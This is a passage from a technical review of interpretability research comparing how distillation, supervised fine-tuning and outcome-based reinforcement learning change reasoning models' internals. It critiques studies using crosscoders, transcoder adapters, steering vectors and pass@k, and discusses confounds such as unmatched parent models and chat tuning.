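A value of 0.5 means that both models share the feature equally, and a value near 1 means that it belongs almost entirely to the distilled model. Most features were close to 0.5. The 100 features with the highest values included some for self-reflection and some for checking a computation.

To test whether such features matter, Baek and Tegmark removed frequently active features with N above 0.5 at words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "Alternatively". The distilled model's scores for those words fell sharply, while the base model's hardly changed. Some of this contrast follows from how they chose the features, because a feature with N above 0.5 has, by definition, a longer vector in the distilled model, so removing it disturbs that model more.

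Baek and Tegmark consistently describe their findings as effects of distillation, which their design can show. Their suggestion that larger distilled models develop more features of their own is less secure, because it rests on three model sizes, and the 14-billion-parameter student had a general-purpose parent while the two smaller students had parents specialised in mathematics.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, isolated the changes more directly. A transcoder normally approximates everything an MLP computes. Their adapter T approximates only what fine-tuning changed:

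MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_distilled(x)

One study trained adapters with 8,192 features in each of the 28 layers for one pair of models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. As a check, the study also built a hybrid from the base model's MLPs and the rest of the distilled model, including its attention. The hybrid wrote short answers and performed much like the base model. Adding the adapters restored the long chains of thought and typically 50% to 90% of the accuracy gain, so the new reasoning behaviour depended on changes in the MLPs.

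A language model then sorted 7,000 of the adapter features by the texts that activated them. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science and code, and 8.6% related to distinctive reasoning behaviours. Hu and colleagues suggest that much of the effect of "reasoning training" may be to add domain knowledge, though they call the measure rough.

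This finding is the most likely to depend on the use of a distilled model. The student was trained on some 600,000 correct solutions from a model almost a hundred times its size and could have learned facts and methods from them. RL with an outcome reward provides no outside solutions to learn from, so we might expect a smaller share of technical features in an RL-trained model. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their model is small and distilled, and they studied only this pair of models.

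### A reward-based explanation for models without a reward

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, go further and offer an explanation based on RL. They recorded each model's activation at the end of every sentence in its own chain of thought and compressed it to a short vector z. They then fitted a switching dynamical system, a statistical model that moves between a few hidden states, each with its own rule for what comes next:

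z(t+1) = A_s · z(t) + b_s + noise

Here s is the hidden state at sentence t. Persistence is the share of steps at which the state stays the same. A second measure, which can be called transition structure, is the distance between the fitted transitions and purely random switching. Three of the four model pairs use a distilled reasoning model. The fourth compares Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B, which Alibaba's Qwen team trained with RL.

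| Base model and reasoning model | RL on the reasoning model? | Persistence | Transition structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and its R1 distillation | No | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and its R1 distillation | No | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-14B and its R1 distillation | No | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | Yes | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

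Transition structure increased in every pair. Persistence, the property in the title, hardly changed in two of the distilled pairs. It rose in both pairs when Harrasse and colleagues used only school mathematics problems that both models in a pair had solved and gave every model five states, from 0.56 to 0.69 in the 1.5-billion-parameter pair and from 0.71 to 0.90 in the 14-billion-parameter pair. The size of the effect therefore depends on the problems and the fitting procedure.

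To explain persistence, Harrasse and colleagues propose that a reward for the whole trajectory favours sticking with a coherent strategy. Suppose a model chooses among K strategies, and continuing the current one is worth at least γ more than the best alternative in all but a fraction δ of cases. If it chooses with a softmax rule at temperature β, so that better strategies are more likely but not certain, they prove that

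P(stay) ≥ (1 − δ) / (1 + (K − 1) · e^(−γ/β))

With five strategies, γ/β = 3 and δ = 0.1, the model stays at least 75% of the time. However, the inequality assumes the advantage γ and does not show that RL produces it. Harrasse and colleagues add that pretraining creates no such pressure because it only rewards next-token prediction. But SFT on traces is also next-token prediction, and in three of their four pairs it is the only training that separates the reasoning model from the base model. The students may have copied the pattern from a teacher that the reward had made persistent, but that would still be an effect of the teacher's text.

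Harrasse and colleagues also used SFT in the run they cite as evidence that the structure emerges during training, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 R1 traces. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the effective number of states rose from 2 to 9 in the first quarter of training, but they acknowledge that persistence fell over the run. The run shows that supervised training on traces can create switching structure without a reward.

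Only the QwQ pair could reflect RL on the reasoning model itself, and its transition structure increased the least, by 0.05 compared with 0.12 to 0.22 in the distilled pairs. This is not enough to show that RL has a weaker effect, because the comparison rests on a single pair of a different size, whose reasoning model may have gone through other training stages. Harrasse and colleagues also ran their main robustness checks, such as shuffling the order of sentences, only on the distilled pairs.

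The study tested causation by nudging two base models' activations towards the transitions it had found in the distilled models. With up to eight attempts per problem, the steered models solved between 22% and 60% of problems that the base models had failed eight times out of eight. The baseline is zero because of this selection, and eight fresh attempts without steering would probably have solved some of the problems. The steering again transfers what distillation produced, rather than what RL produced.

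Harrasse and colleagues labelled sentences by their role in the reasoning and found that self-checking was concentrated in particular states. In the smallest distilled model, 68% of self-checking sentences fell into one state. Sentences that laid out a plan were spread more widely, so with this method they found no clear "planning" state, even where the model was writing out a plan.

### The case for distilled models

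Distilled models can still provide evidence about RL-trained ones. Their teacher was trained with RL, and the students write the same kind of long chain of thought, with the same checks and changes of approach. If similar behaviour comes from similar mechanisms, a student that fits on one or two graphics cards is a convenient substitute for R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The students' training history is also simpler than R1's, since each was made from a published model in a single supervised stage.

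Distilled models are most useful for showing what a model can learn from the text of reasoning traces alone. Any change that appears in a student can occur without rewarding that student. The result from Ward and colleagues therefore shows that an existing direction can become connected to backtracking without RL on the student. Distillation might also strengthen plan representations, since a student predicts text better if it tracks where the text is heading, as does a base model in pretraining. Finding stronger plan representations in a distilled model would then be evidence about its training text, and not finding them would not show that RL fails to create them.

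Substituting a distilled model for an RL-trained one also requires that both produce the behaviour through the same internal mechanisms. The next section covers experiments that test this directly by training comparable models with both methods. There are also reasons to doubt it that don't depend on those experiments.

### Copying a word without its cause

SFT makes a student more likely to write "Wait" where the teacher wrote it, and the student can use any cue that predicts the word. Suppose a teacher proposes ten answers, three of them wrong, and writes "Wait" after only the wrong ones because an internal state registers the error. A student that cannot detect the errors, and has no other cue, minimises its loss by giving "Wait" a probability of 30% after every answer. It will then write "Wait" as often as the teacher does, but regardless of whether the answer is wrong. Counting "wait"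 and "hmm", as Ward and colleagues did to measure backtracking, would not distinguish the student from the teacher.

Under outcome-based RL, hesitating after a real error raises the chance of a correct answer more than hesitating at random, so the reward can strengthen an internal state that detects errors. This may not happen, because a correct answer gets the full reward even after several pointless hesitations.

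Hu and colleagues found shallow hesitation in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They gave their adapter-based copy of the model a competition problem, and it correctly concluded that the answer was 70, but its most likely next word was "Wait". The largest contributions to this prediction came from features that directly promote hesitation words. Those features drew on "template" features, which respond to formatting tokens in the prompt, and on the words of the text, including earlier uses of "wait". Neither the proposed answer nor any feature for checking or uncertainty contributed meaningfully. The pattern was similar in other cases, including one in which a typo in the prompt seemed to have confused the model.

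Removing 4,812 hesitation features and 811 template features, together about 2.4% of the total, cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and the average response length from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025, so most of the hesitations contributed little to correct answers, although some may have helped on harder problems. The adapters cover only the MLPs, so an error check that relied on changes to attention would not appear among their features.

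In a steered example from Baek and Tegmark, a distilled model used "wait" to introduce an error instead of correcting one. They amplified a feature that made the model deliberate at length, and asked it for 5 − 1. The model counted down too far and wrote, "Wait, so I'm at 1 then. That seems right."

None of these studies examined R1's internals, so R1 itself may hesitate for equally shallow reasons. DeepSeek-AI reports in *DeepSeek-R1* that R1-Zero suddenly began using "wait" more often in its reflections during RL, with no teacher to imitate, but this is also a word count and doesn't show why the model uses the word. Written plans are also hard to interpret, because a student can learn that solutions tend to open with "First I'll find the slope, then the intercept" and reproduce the sentence without any internal state that guides the later steps.

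## Experiments that set distillation and reinforcement learning side by side

A distilled model and an RL-trained model may produce the same "Wait" through different internal mechanisms, and studying only distilled models can't show whether they do. Several groups have applied the same tools to both kinds of model, and they generally find that SFT on another model's traces changes a model's internals more than RL does. It is less clear how much of that difference comes from the reward, because the models usually differ in other ways too.

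### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

Venhoff and colleagues ran the most detailed of these comparisons. They took nine pairs of base and reasoning models and tried to rebuild each reasoning model's performance by adding a few interpretable components to the base model. Four of the reasoning models are R1 distillations, and four are zero-RL models from the Open-Reasoner-Zero series. The ninth is QwQ-32B, which they class as mixed because its developers used both SFT and RL. The procedure has four steps:

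1. Sort the reasoning model's sentences into categories. The researchers average the model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning and train a very small SAE on the averages. A language model then names each feature from the sentences that activate it, for example "Numeric Computation" or "Problem Restatement".
2. Find the places where the base model would have continued differently. The base model reads the reasoning model's solutions token by token. Wherever its most probable next token differs from the one the reasoning model wrote, that position becomes a training example, and the SAE assigns it to a category.
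3. Train one steering vector per category in the base model, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.
4. Let the base model write while the reasoning model reads along. Where the two disagree about the next token, the SAE picks a category from the reasoning model's activations, and the matching vector steers the base model.

In the third step, the steered activation at a position with category c is

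h′ = h + α(h, c) · v_c

where h is the base model's activation, v_c is the vector for the category, and α is a strength that a small network computes from h. Training adjusts the vectors and this network to minimise −log p(t), where t is the token the reasoning model wrote. Results vary between training runs, so Venhoff and colleagues trained three sets of vectors for each pair and kept the one that did best on separate validation questions.

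They call the combination of base model, vectors and classifier a hybrid model, and they score it by the gap recovered:

gap recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model accuracy − base accuracy)

They interpret the vectors as reasoning mechanisms and the classifier as the knowledge of when to use them. If the hybrid does well, the base model could already carry out the reasoning steps and lacked only the knowledge of when to use them. If it does badly, training may have added something that a single direction in the base model can't elicit.

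According to the abstract of the 2026 conference paper by Venhoff and colleagues, the hybrids recovered roughly 76% of the gap for the RL-trained models and 11% for the distilled ones. The vectors also reached a far lower loss when the categories came from purely RL-trained models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

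### The pairs behind the averages

The two averages come from models of different sizes and with different parents:

| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | Tokens steered on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 23.4% |
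| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | RL | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | RL | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | RL | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | SFT and RL | 22.7% |

Only the three largest reasoning models started from the same base model. Even the two models with 1.5 billion parameters started from different ones, the distilled model from one specialised in mathematics and the RL-trained model from a general one.

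At 32 billion parameters, the hybrids of Venhoff and colleagues recovered about 68% of the gap for Open-Reasoner-Zero, 20% for the R1 distillation and 20% for QwQ, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. Recovery is therefore still higher for RL than for distillation when the parent is the same, but by a factor of about three and a half instead of about seven. The other three distilled models, which have no RL-trained counterpart with the same parent, average about 5%.

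The 11% figure also seems to include QwQ, since the four distilled pairs alone average about 8.5% and adding QwQ brings the average to 10.7%. Including QwQ matters because, unlike the distilled models, it received RL. If RL only taught timing, and SFT were absent or minor, QwQ should have behaved like Open-Reasoner-Zero. Its low score suggests that SFT determines how well this method can rebuild a model, whether or not RL follows, but this is a guess because the sample has only one model trained with both.

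The two models in the 32B comparison have the same parent, which holds P constant in the sum from the first section, but their training data still differ. The R1 distillation learned from DeepSeek's traces and general chat examples, while Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning on its own answers to a different set of problems.

### Weak vectors or new abilities

Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery may be due to weak vectors rather than a lack of ability in the base model. Several details of the method make weak vectors a serious possibility for the distilled models.

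One confound is the length of the training examples. The vectors were trained on solutions cut off at 2,048 tokens. The texts in DeepSeek's distillation data averaged more than twice that length, and the answers that Hu and colleagues collected from one distilled model were nearly four times that length. The vectors for distilled models may therefore have been trained mostly on the openings of long solutions, with few examples of how the model recovers from a dead end or settles on an answer.

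The categories can also be too coarse. For the distilled 14B model, two categories, "Problem Restatement" and "Metacognitive Markers", made up 99% of the steered positions on MATH500. A hybrid that does little more than restate the problem and comment on its own thinking is unlikely to match the original, regardless of what the base model can do. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, the three most frequent categories covered only 58% of the steered positions, so that hybrid used a wider range of steps.

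The base model's score also affects the share of the gap recovered, because it sets the size of the gap between the base and reasoning models. Venhoff and colleagues gave the base models a bare question-and-answer prompt, so that any reasoning would come from the vectors. They told the reasoning models to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. Suppose a reasoning model scores 80%, its hybrid 70% and the base model 40%. The hybrid recovers 75% of the gap. If a better prompt raised the base model's score to 60% without changing the hybrid's, the hybrid would recover only 50%.

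This problem may be worse in the smallest RL pairs. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B, "Answer Declarations" accounted for 32% of steered positions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some sentences in this category begin with an answer tag that the model's prompt template specifies. Part of the vectors' effect there may have been to make the base model state its answer clearly, which a few worked examples in the prompt might also have done. The three 32-billion-parameter pairs share a base model, so its prompt alone can't explain why one hybrid did so much better than the others.

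An earlier version of the study shows how strongly the result depends on the method. It covered five of the nine pairs and reported much higher recovery for models that learned from SFT:

| Reasoning model | Gap recovered on MATH500, earlier version | Average over three benchmarks, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57% | about 20% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | about 20% |

The columns use different sets of benchmarks, but the earlier version also reported 82% and 58% on GSM8K for the same two pairs, so the choice of benchmark doesn't account for the drop. In that version, Venhoff and colleagues described QwQ as trained directly by RL and took its 91% recovery as strong evidence that RL teaches timing. In the later version, they classified QwQ as mixed and reported a lower recovery, at the level of a distilled model.

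Three features of the earlier method probably helped the hybrid. Both the base model and the hybrid received a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers tried each vector at several strengths and kept the token to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability, so the reasoning model determined some of the words. They also added a general "bias vector", trained on whole reasoning traces, to the vectors for individual categories.

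They tested the contribution of these parts on QwQ, where the base model scored 63.4%, the full hybrid 84.4% and QwQ itself 86.4%:

| Version of the hybrid | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Bias vector only | 76.8% |
| Bias vector, and category vectors applied at random | 77.8% |
| Bias vector, and random directions in place of the category vectors | 77.2% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% |

The category vectors added about seven points, but only when the right one was applied at the right time, which supports the claim about timing. However, the bias vector alone recovered 58% of the gap. A single direction applied regardless of the problem can't encode a schedule of reasoning steps. It more likely makes the base model write careful worked solutions in general, perhaps as a better prompt would. The percentage of the gap recovered is also unstable when the gap is small. On GSM8K, the 82% recovered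 was 1.8 points out of 2.2. The same base model also scored 59.4% on MATH500 in one pair and 63.4% in another.

The reasoning model might also pass parts of the solution to the base model through its choice of vectors. With ten categories, each steered position can carry up to 3.3 bits, so a 1,000-token solution steered at 6% of its tokens can carry about 200 bits, while a three-digit answer needs about 10. This capacity is larger than Venhoff and colleagues suggested in the earlier version, where they argued that 15 vectors carry too little information to encode answers to hundreds of different problems. There is no evidence that the hybrids worked this way, and this explanation would not account for the advantage of the RL pairs, where the researchers steered fewer tokens.

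A simpler explanation for that advantage is that RL changes a model's output less than SFT on outside text does, as Shenfeld and colleagues found. If a reasoning model has stayed close to its base model, the base model already gives the reasoning model's tokens a fair probability, and a small change is enough to make it produce them. That would lower the vectors' loss and raise the gap recovered. Both findings would then have the same cause, and neither would show whether training changed the model's timing or its ability.

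The result still suggests that something about Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B makes it easier to rebuild from Qwen2.5-32B than two models that learned partly or wholly from written traces. But even a recovery of 100% would not rule out that RL had created a plan representation, meaning a state that selects the next step for the sake of a later result. The hybrid takes its decisions about what to do next from the reasoning model's activations, which could contain such a state. The base model would then be carrying out steps that had been planned in the reasoning model.

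### Training both models from the same parent

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, avoided the problem of unmatched parents by training their own models. They made two models from Qwen3-4B-Base and two from Qwen2.5-7B, all using the same 47,000 mathematics problems. In each pair, they trained one model by SFT on solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with the incorrect solutions removed. They trained the other by GRPO, with a reward for a correct final answer and no KL penalty.

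| Model | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 77.6% | 86.9% |
| After SFT | 69.2% | 30.1% | 79.4% |
| After GRPO | 71.4% | 76.1% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.0% | 20.1% | 78.5% |
| After SFT | 68.4% | 19.6% | 51.8% |
| After GRPO | 77.0% | 50.5% | 89.5% |

In the larger model, the two methods raised mathematics scores by similar amounts, but SFT severely damaged performance on everyday knowledge and GRPO did not. The mathematics problems came from an earlier controlled study, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025). That study had linked the same kind of forgetting to larger drift in models' representations and outputs after SFT.

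Shi and colleagues then fitted a crosscoder to all three models at once: the parent, the SFT model and the RL model. Separate crosscoders for each pair can't show whether a feature is new in both descendants or in only one, because each crosscoder learns its own dictionary. For the joint version, they extended Baek and Tegmark's measure to three models, so that a feature's share in model i is

S_i = ‖d_i‖ / (‖d_parent‖ + ‖d_SFT‖ + ‖d_RL‖)

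A feature that all three models use equally has a share of one third in each. Many features had a high share in the SFT model, while far fewer did in the RL model. The same pattern appeared in crosscoders fitted to pairs of models and when the experiment was repeated with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the parent.

Shi and colleagues attribute the difference solely to the training paradigm, but the SFT model also learned from a teacher's text and had a learning rate 50 times as high as the RL model's (5 × 10⁻⁵ against 10⁻⁶). Developers commonly use much lower rates for RL, so this is a realistic comparison of two recipes, but the larger steps alone could produce more new features. In addition, half of the text used to fit the crosscoders was R1's reasoning traces, which resemble the SFT model's training data more than anything the RL model had learned to write, so features specific to the RL model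 were less likely to appear.

The notation from the first section shows what such a contrast can measure. If the prompts, the text and the tool's errors are the same for both descendants, then

[M(SFT) − M(parent)] − [M(RL) − M(parent)] = T − R

A positive result means that the teacher's text changed M more than the reward did, but R may still be large, small or zero. The second bracket is more useful here because it compares a model before and after RL, with no teacher or chat tuning in between. Shi and colleagues therefore have the kind of model pair that studies of planning lack, but they studied general reasoning and did not look for plans.

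They also followed the features through training by listing the 50 features most specific to the trained model at each of five checkpoints. The SFT lists overlapped heavily from early on, while the RL lists had almost nothing in common until near the end. They interpret this as a continuing search during RL. But each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, and they note that features from separately trained crosscoders need not correspond. The high overlap for SFT suggests that many did. In the RL model, however, few features stood out from the rest, so small fitting errors could have reshuffled the top 50 even if the model had hardly changed.

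Park, Jeong and Kang found a similar pattern in attention heads. The heads that emerged during SFT and distillation tended to accumulate and stay, while GRPO activated fewer heads and dropped many of them as training went on. Finding similar turnover with two such different tools makes it more plausible that the effect is real. This evidence isn't decisive, because Park and colleagues tested each model on prompts in its own answer style, which also changes during RL.

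Shi and colleagues selected questions that the parent had answered wrongly and the RL model correctly. They looked for features that were more active in the RL model on these questions and kept those that recurred across five benchmarks outside mathematics. This left 50 features for the 4B model and 16 for the 7B model. Setting these features to zero made the RL model fail on 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Amplifying them in the parent let it answer 12.5% to 56% of the questions correctly. Shi and colleagues conclude that the parent already had the knowledge and lacked only a control signal.

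The selection weakens this conclusion, as it did in the steering experiment by Harrasse and colleagues, because the parent's score could only rise. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random will be right 25% of the time, and one that avoids its first answer and picks evenly among the others will be right 33% of the time. Most of the reported gains are between 20% and 40%. On PIQA, a two-option test that Shi and colleagues held out as a check, the gains were 28% and 33%, less than the 50% that guessing would give. They do not report a test with randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the features they found.

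### Supervised training followed by RL

Developers often run RL after SFT instead of choosing between them, as DeepSeek did for R1. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared models from these two stages in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then trained the resulting checkpoint with a variant of GRPO. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was already chat-tuned, so the experiment is about how further training changes an assistant rather than a base model.

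They looked for the attention heads that each model uses to answer chemistry questions. For each question, they made an altered version, for example with a different molecule, and ran the model on both. They then replaced a head's activation with a mixture:

ã = (1 − m) · a_original + m · a_altered

Each head has its own m between 0 and 1. An optimiser searched for the values that made the model give the answer to the altered question while changing as few heads as possible. The selected heads form the model's "circuit" for the task.

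| Model | Heads in the circuit | Share of the parent's circuit retained |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 297 (51.6% of all heads) | |
| After SFT | about 265 (46.0%) | 52% |
| After SFT and RL | about 296 (51.4%) | 68% |

Rojas Nunez and colleagues describe SFT as compressing the task into fewer, more specialised heads, and RL as keeping more of the original circuit. If RL started from the SFT checkpoint, it must have brought back heads that SFT had removed. Their account is not quite consistent, however, since they also plot both methods as starting from the parent's full circuit.

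The retained shares are less impressive when compared with chance, because each circuit contains about half of the model's heads and even two unrelated circuits would overlap a good deal. On average, a random 46.0% of the heads would include 46% of the parent's circuit, and a random 51.4% would include 51%. The SFT circuit therefore exceeds chance by about 6 percentage points and the RL circuit by about 17. RL still retains more, but it is surprising that the SFT circuit shares so little with the parent's. Either SFT rebuilt most of the mechanism, or the search finds a different set of heads each time. Repeating the search on the same model would distinguish these explanations.

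The study also found that the RL model's outputs had a larger KL divergence from the parent than the SFT model's did. Shenfeld and colleagues found the opposite with a model of the same size, also on science questions, but they ran RL directly from the starting model. When RL follows SFT, it adds its own changes to those SFT has already made. Whether RL appears to keep a model close to its parent may therefore depend on the checkpoint from which RL started.

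The same issue arises with QwQ. Venhoff and colleagues found that a model trained with SFT and then RL resembled a distilled model on their measure. The other study measured the overlap of attention heads and found that a model with both stages was closer to its parent than the SFT model was. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so these results don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule about what RL does after SFT.

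### Does RL add abilities or bring them out?

These studies are part of a wider dispute about whether outcome-based RL can teach a model to do anything its base model could not. One reason to doubt it is that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from questions it fails on every attempt.

Yue, Chen and colleagues compared the behaviour of RL-trained and distilled models with that of their base models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. RL-trained models did better than their base models when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k was large. Distilled models could solve problems that their base models could not. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL made models better at finding solutions they could already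 produce, while distillation could introduce new ones. Venhoff and colleagues later drew the same distinction from activations.

There is similar evidence in two studies that Venhoff and colleagues cite. *Echo Chamber* (2025) found that RL mainly amplifies patterns from pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reported that RL on a single well-chosen problem can markedly improve reasoning. One problem can't teach much mathematics, so most of that improvement must draw on what the model had already learned.

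One reply is that pass@k is too generous to base models. It usually checks only the final answer, which a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach by faulty reasoning or a guess. Guessing can work on AIME, for instance, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The result also depends on the models and the number of attempts. *Beyond Imitation* reports a gain within 64 attempts that is hard to explain if RL only makes existing solutions more frequent.

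A deeper disagreement concerns what should count as new. Suppose that a solution needs ten steps, and that a base model chooses each step correctly half the time, independently of the others. It will complete the whole solution about once in a thousand attempts:

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

With 1,000 attempts, the model has a 62% chance of solving the problem at least once, so a researcher using pass@k would say that it can often solve it. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model completes the solution in 35% of attempts. By the standard of pass@k, RL has mostly made an existing solution more likely.

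Yet RL could get from 50% to 90% in at least two ways. It might strengthen ten separate habits, each triggered by the text just before it. It might also build one internal state that represents the goal and guides all ten choices. The second would be a new plan representation, and the base model's rare successes would not reveal that the base model lacked it. So even if the sceptics are right that RL adds no new abilities, the question of whether it makes models plan could remain open.

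## Chat tuning and the choice of starting checkpoint

To tell whether RL created an internal state that represents a goal, a researcher has to know what the model's internals looked like just before RL. The choice of comparison model therefore matters as much as the choice of reasoning model, and is easy to get wrong. The reasoning model may have started from different weights, or the two models may also differ by chat tuning. Even the right base model may have learned so much reasoning during pretraining that RL had little to add.

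### The parents of the distilled models

The R1-Distill models look like a single family that differs only in size, but they started from three kinds of model. On its model card, DeepSeek lists these parents:

| Distilled model | Parent | Kind of parent |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics-specialised |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics-specialised |
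| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | General base model |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | General base model |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | General base model |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Instruct model |

As size increases across this family, the starting checkpoints also change from mathematics models to general ones and then to a chat assistant, so a plot of some measure against size mixes the two changes. The largest model's correct "before" model is already chat-tuned, so comparing them can't show what happens when a base model becomes a reasoning model.

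Other documents give conflicting base models for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. NVIDIA lists Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, whereas DeepSeek's model card lists plain Llama-3.1-8B. *DeepSeek-R1* may have added to the confusion by comparing the distilled models with "their original instruction-tuned counterparts". DeepSeek's card is the better authority because DeepSeek trained the models.

In the notation of the first section, and leaving interactions aside, the distilled model differs from its true parent by T, the effect of the teacher's text. The instruct model differs from the same parent by C, the effect of chat tuning. A researcher who uses the instruct model as the "before" model therefore measures

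M(distilled) − M(instruct) = T − C

If chat tuning strengthened an internal property and distillation did not change it, the result would be negative. Reasoning training would then seem to have damaged a property that the distilled model never had.

Something like this may have happened in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, a study by Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) of how models represent word meanings. They used a task in which people had judged which of two words is closer in meaning to a third, such as whether "rat" or "meow" is closer to "cat". They recorded each model's activations for the three words and took the word whose activation was more similar to that of the third as the model's choice. The score is the share of 2,539 such questions on which the model agrees with most people, measured at the layer where agreement is highest. Individual people agree with the majority 82% of the time.

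| Size | Qwen2.5, pretrained only | Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | R1 distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Linhardt and colleagues call the distilled models' scores comparably low. They speculate that a reasoning model relies less on easily decodable representations because it can work out the meaning over a long chain of thought. But the distilled models score about as well as Qwen2.5 does before instruction tuning, so they may lack the training that raises the score. At 7 billion parameters, the distilled model scores 8 points lower than the instruct model and 5 points higher than the pretrained one, so whether reasoning training seems to have helped or harmed depends on which of the two is used as the baseline.

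Both distilled models started from Qwen2.5-Math, which Linhardt and colleagues did not test, so neither column is the right comparison. They acknowledge that "the reasoning component is confounded with the math-focused training of the base model".

The effect of such a mistake varies by model family. Instruction tuning raised the score by 11 to 14 points in the Qwen2.5 models but by only 1 point in Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the gain in Qwen2.5 may come from the prompt, since the instruct models were given each word inside a chat template and the pretrained models were given the word alone.

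### What chat tuning changes inside a model

Choosing the right ancestor doesn't solve the problem if the developer chat-tuned the model before RL. Nainani and colleagues' comparison of the base and instruct versions of Gemma-2-2B suggested that instruction tuning may refine planning, so we can't assume that C is zero for plan representations.

Distilled models also get some chat tuning, from the general examples in DeepSeek's distillation data. These make up about 22% of the examples but about 6% of the tokens, because they average about 1,400 tokens, compared with more than 6,000 for mathematics. R1 distillations therefore include a little of C as well as T, and no intermediate checkpoint separates the two.

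*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of preference-tuning methods. It compares six methods on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, using versions of the same set of human-style preference judgements throughout. DPO and SimPO directly raise the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. ORPO adds a similar term to SFT, and KTO uses single answers labelled good or bad. PPO and GRPO are RL algorithms, but here they were applied to preference data, so neither counts as outcome-based RL as this report uses the term.

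After training, Sinha and colleagues measured how accurately a probe could tell preferred from rejected answers, using the difference between the model's activations on the two. These are the accuracies at each model's best layer:

| Training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| DPO | 76.7% | 80.3% | 84.7% |
| ORPO | 76.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% |
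| PPO | 76.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| SimPO | 76.6% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| GRPO | 81.8% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| KTO | 92.2% | 95.8% | 97.0% |

Preference tuning can lower, raise or barely change the probe's accuracy, depending on the method and the model, so researchers cannot estimate C once and subtract it from every comparison. They also cannot infer the size of the internal change from the models' answers. KTO raised the probe's accuracy on the Llama model by 11 points, but the model's average score on a conversation benchmark moved only from 6.33 to 6.31 out of 10.

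The size of the KTO effect is uncertain because the probe may have had an easier task with KTO's data. Sinha and colleagues drew the probe's examples from the version of the data that matched each training method, and KTO's version consists of separate labelled answers instead of matched pairs. Running the same answers through all the models would settle this.

The study also fitted crosscoders to each model before and after tuning. Sinha and colleagues report that DPO mainly rotated shared features, ORPO weakened them and KTO built on them. This evidence is weaker than the probe results for two reasons. First, about 95% of the crosscoder features were inactive by the end of training. Second, 17 of the 18 crosscoders used a norm share of 0.5 as the cutoff for calling a feature specific to the tuned model. Both models use a feature equally at that value, so a feature only slightly longer in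 the tuned model could count as new. Sinha and colleagues did not intervene on the features, and they present their findings as diagnostic rather than causal.

All three starting models had already gone through instruction tuning, so the experiment measures the effect of one more round of preference tuning, applied through small add-on matrices instead of the full set of weights. Turning a base model into an assistant takes much more training and could change the model's internals more.

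### When the whole pipeline hides the RL step

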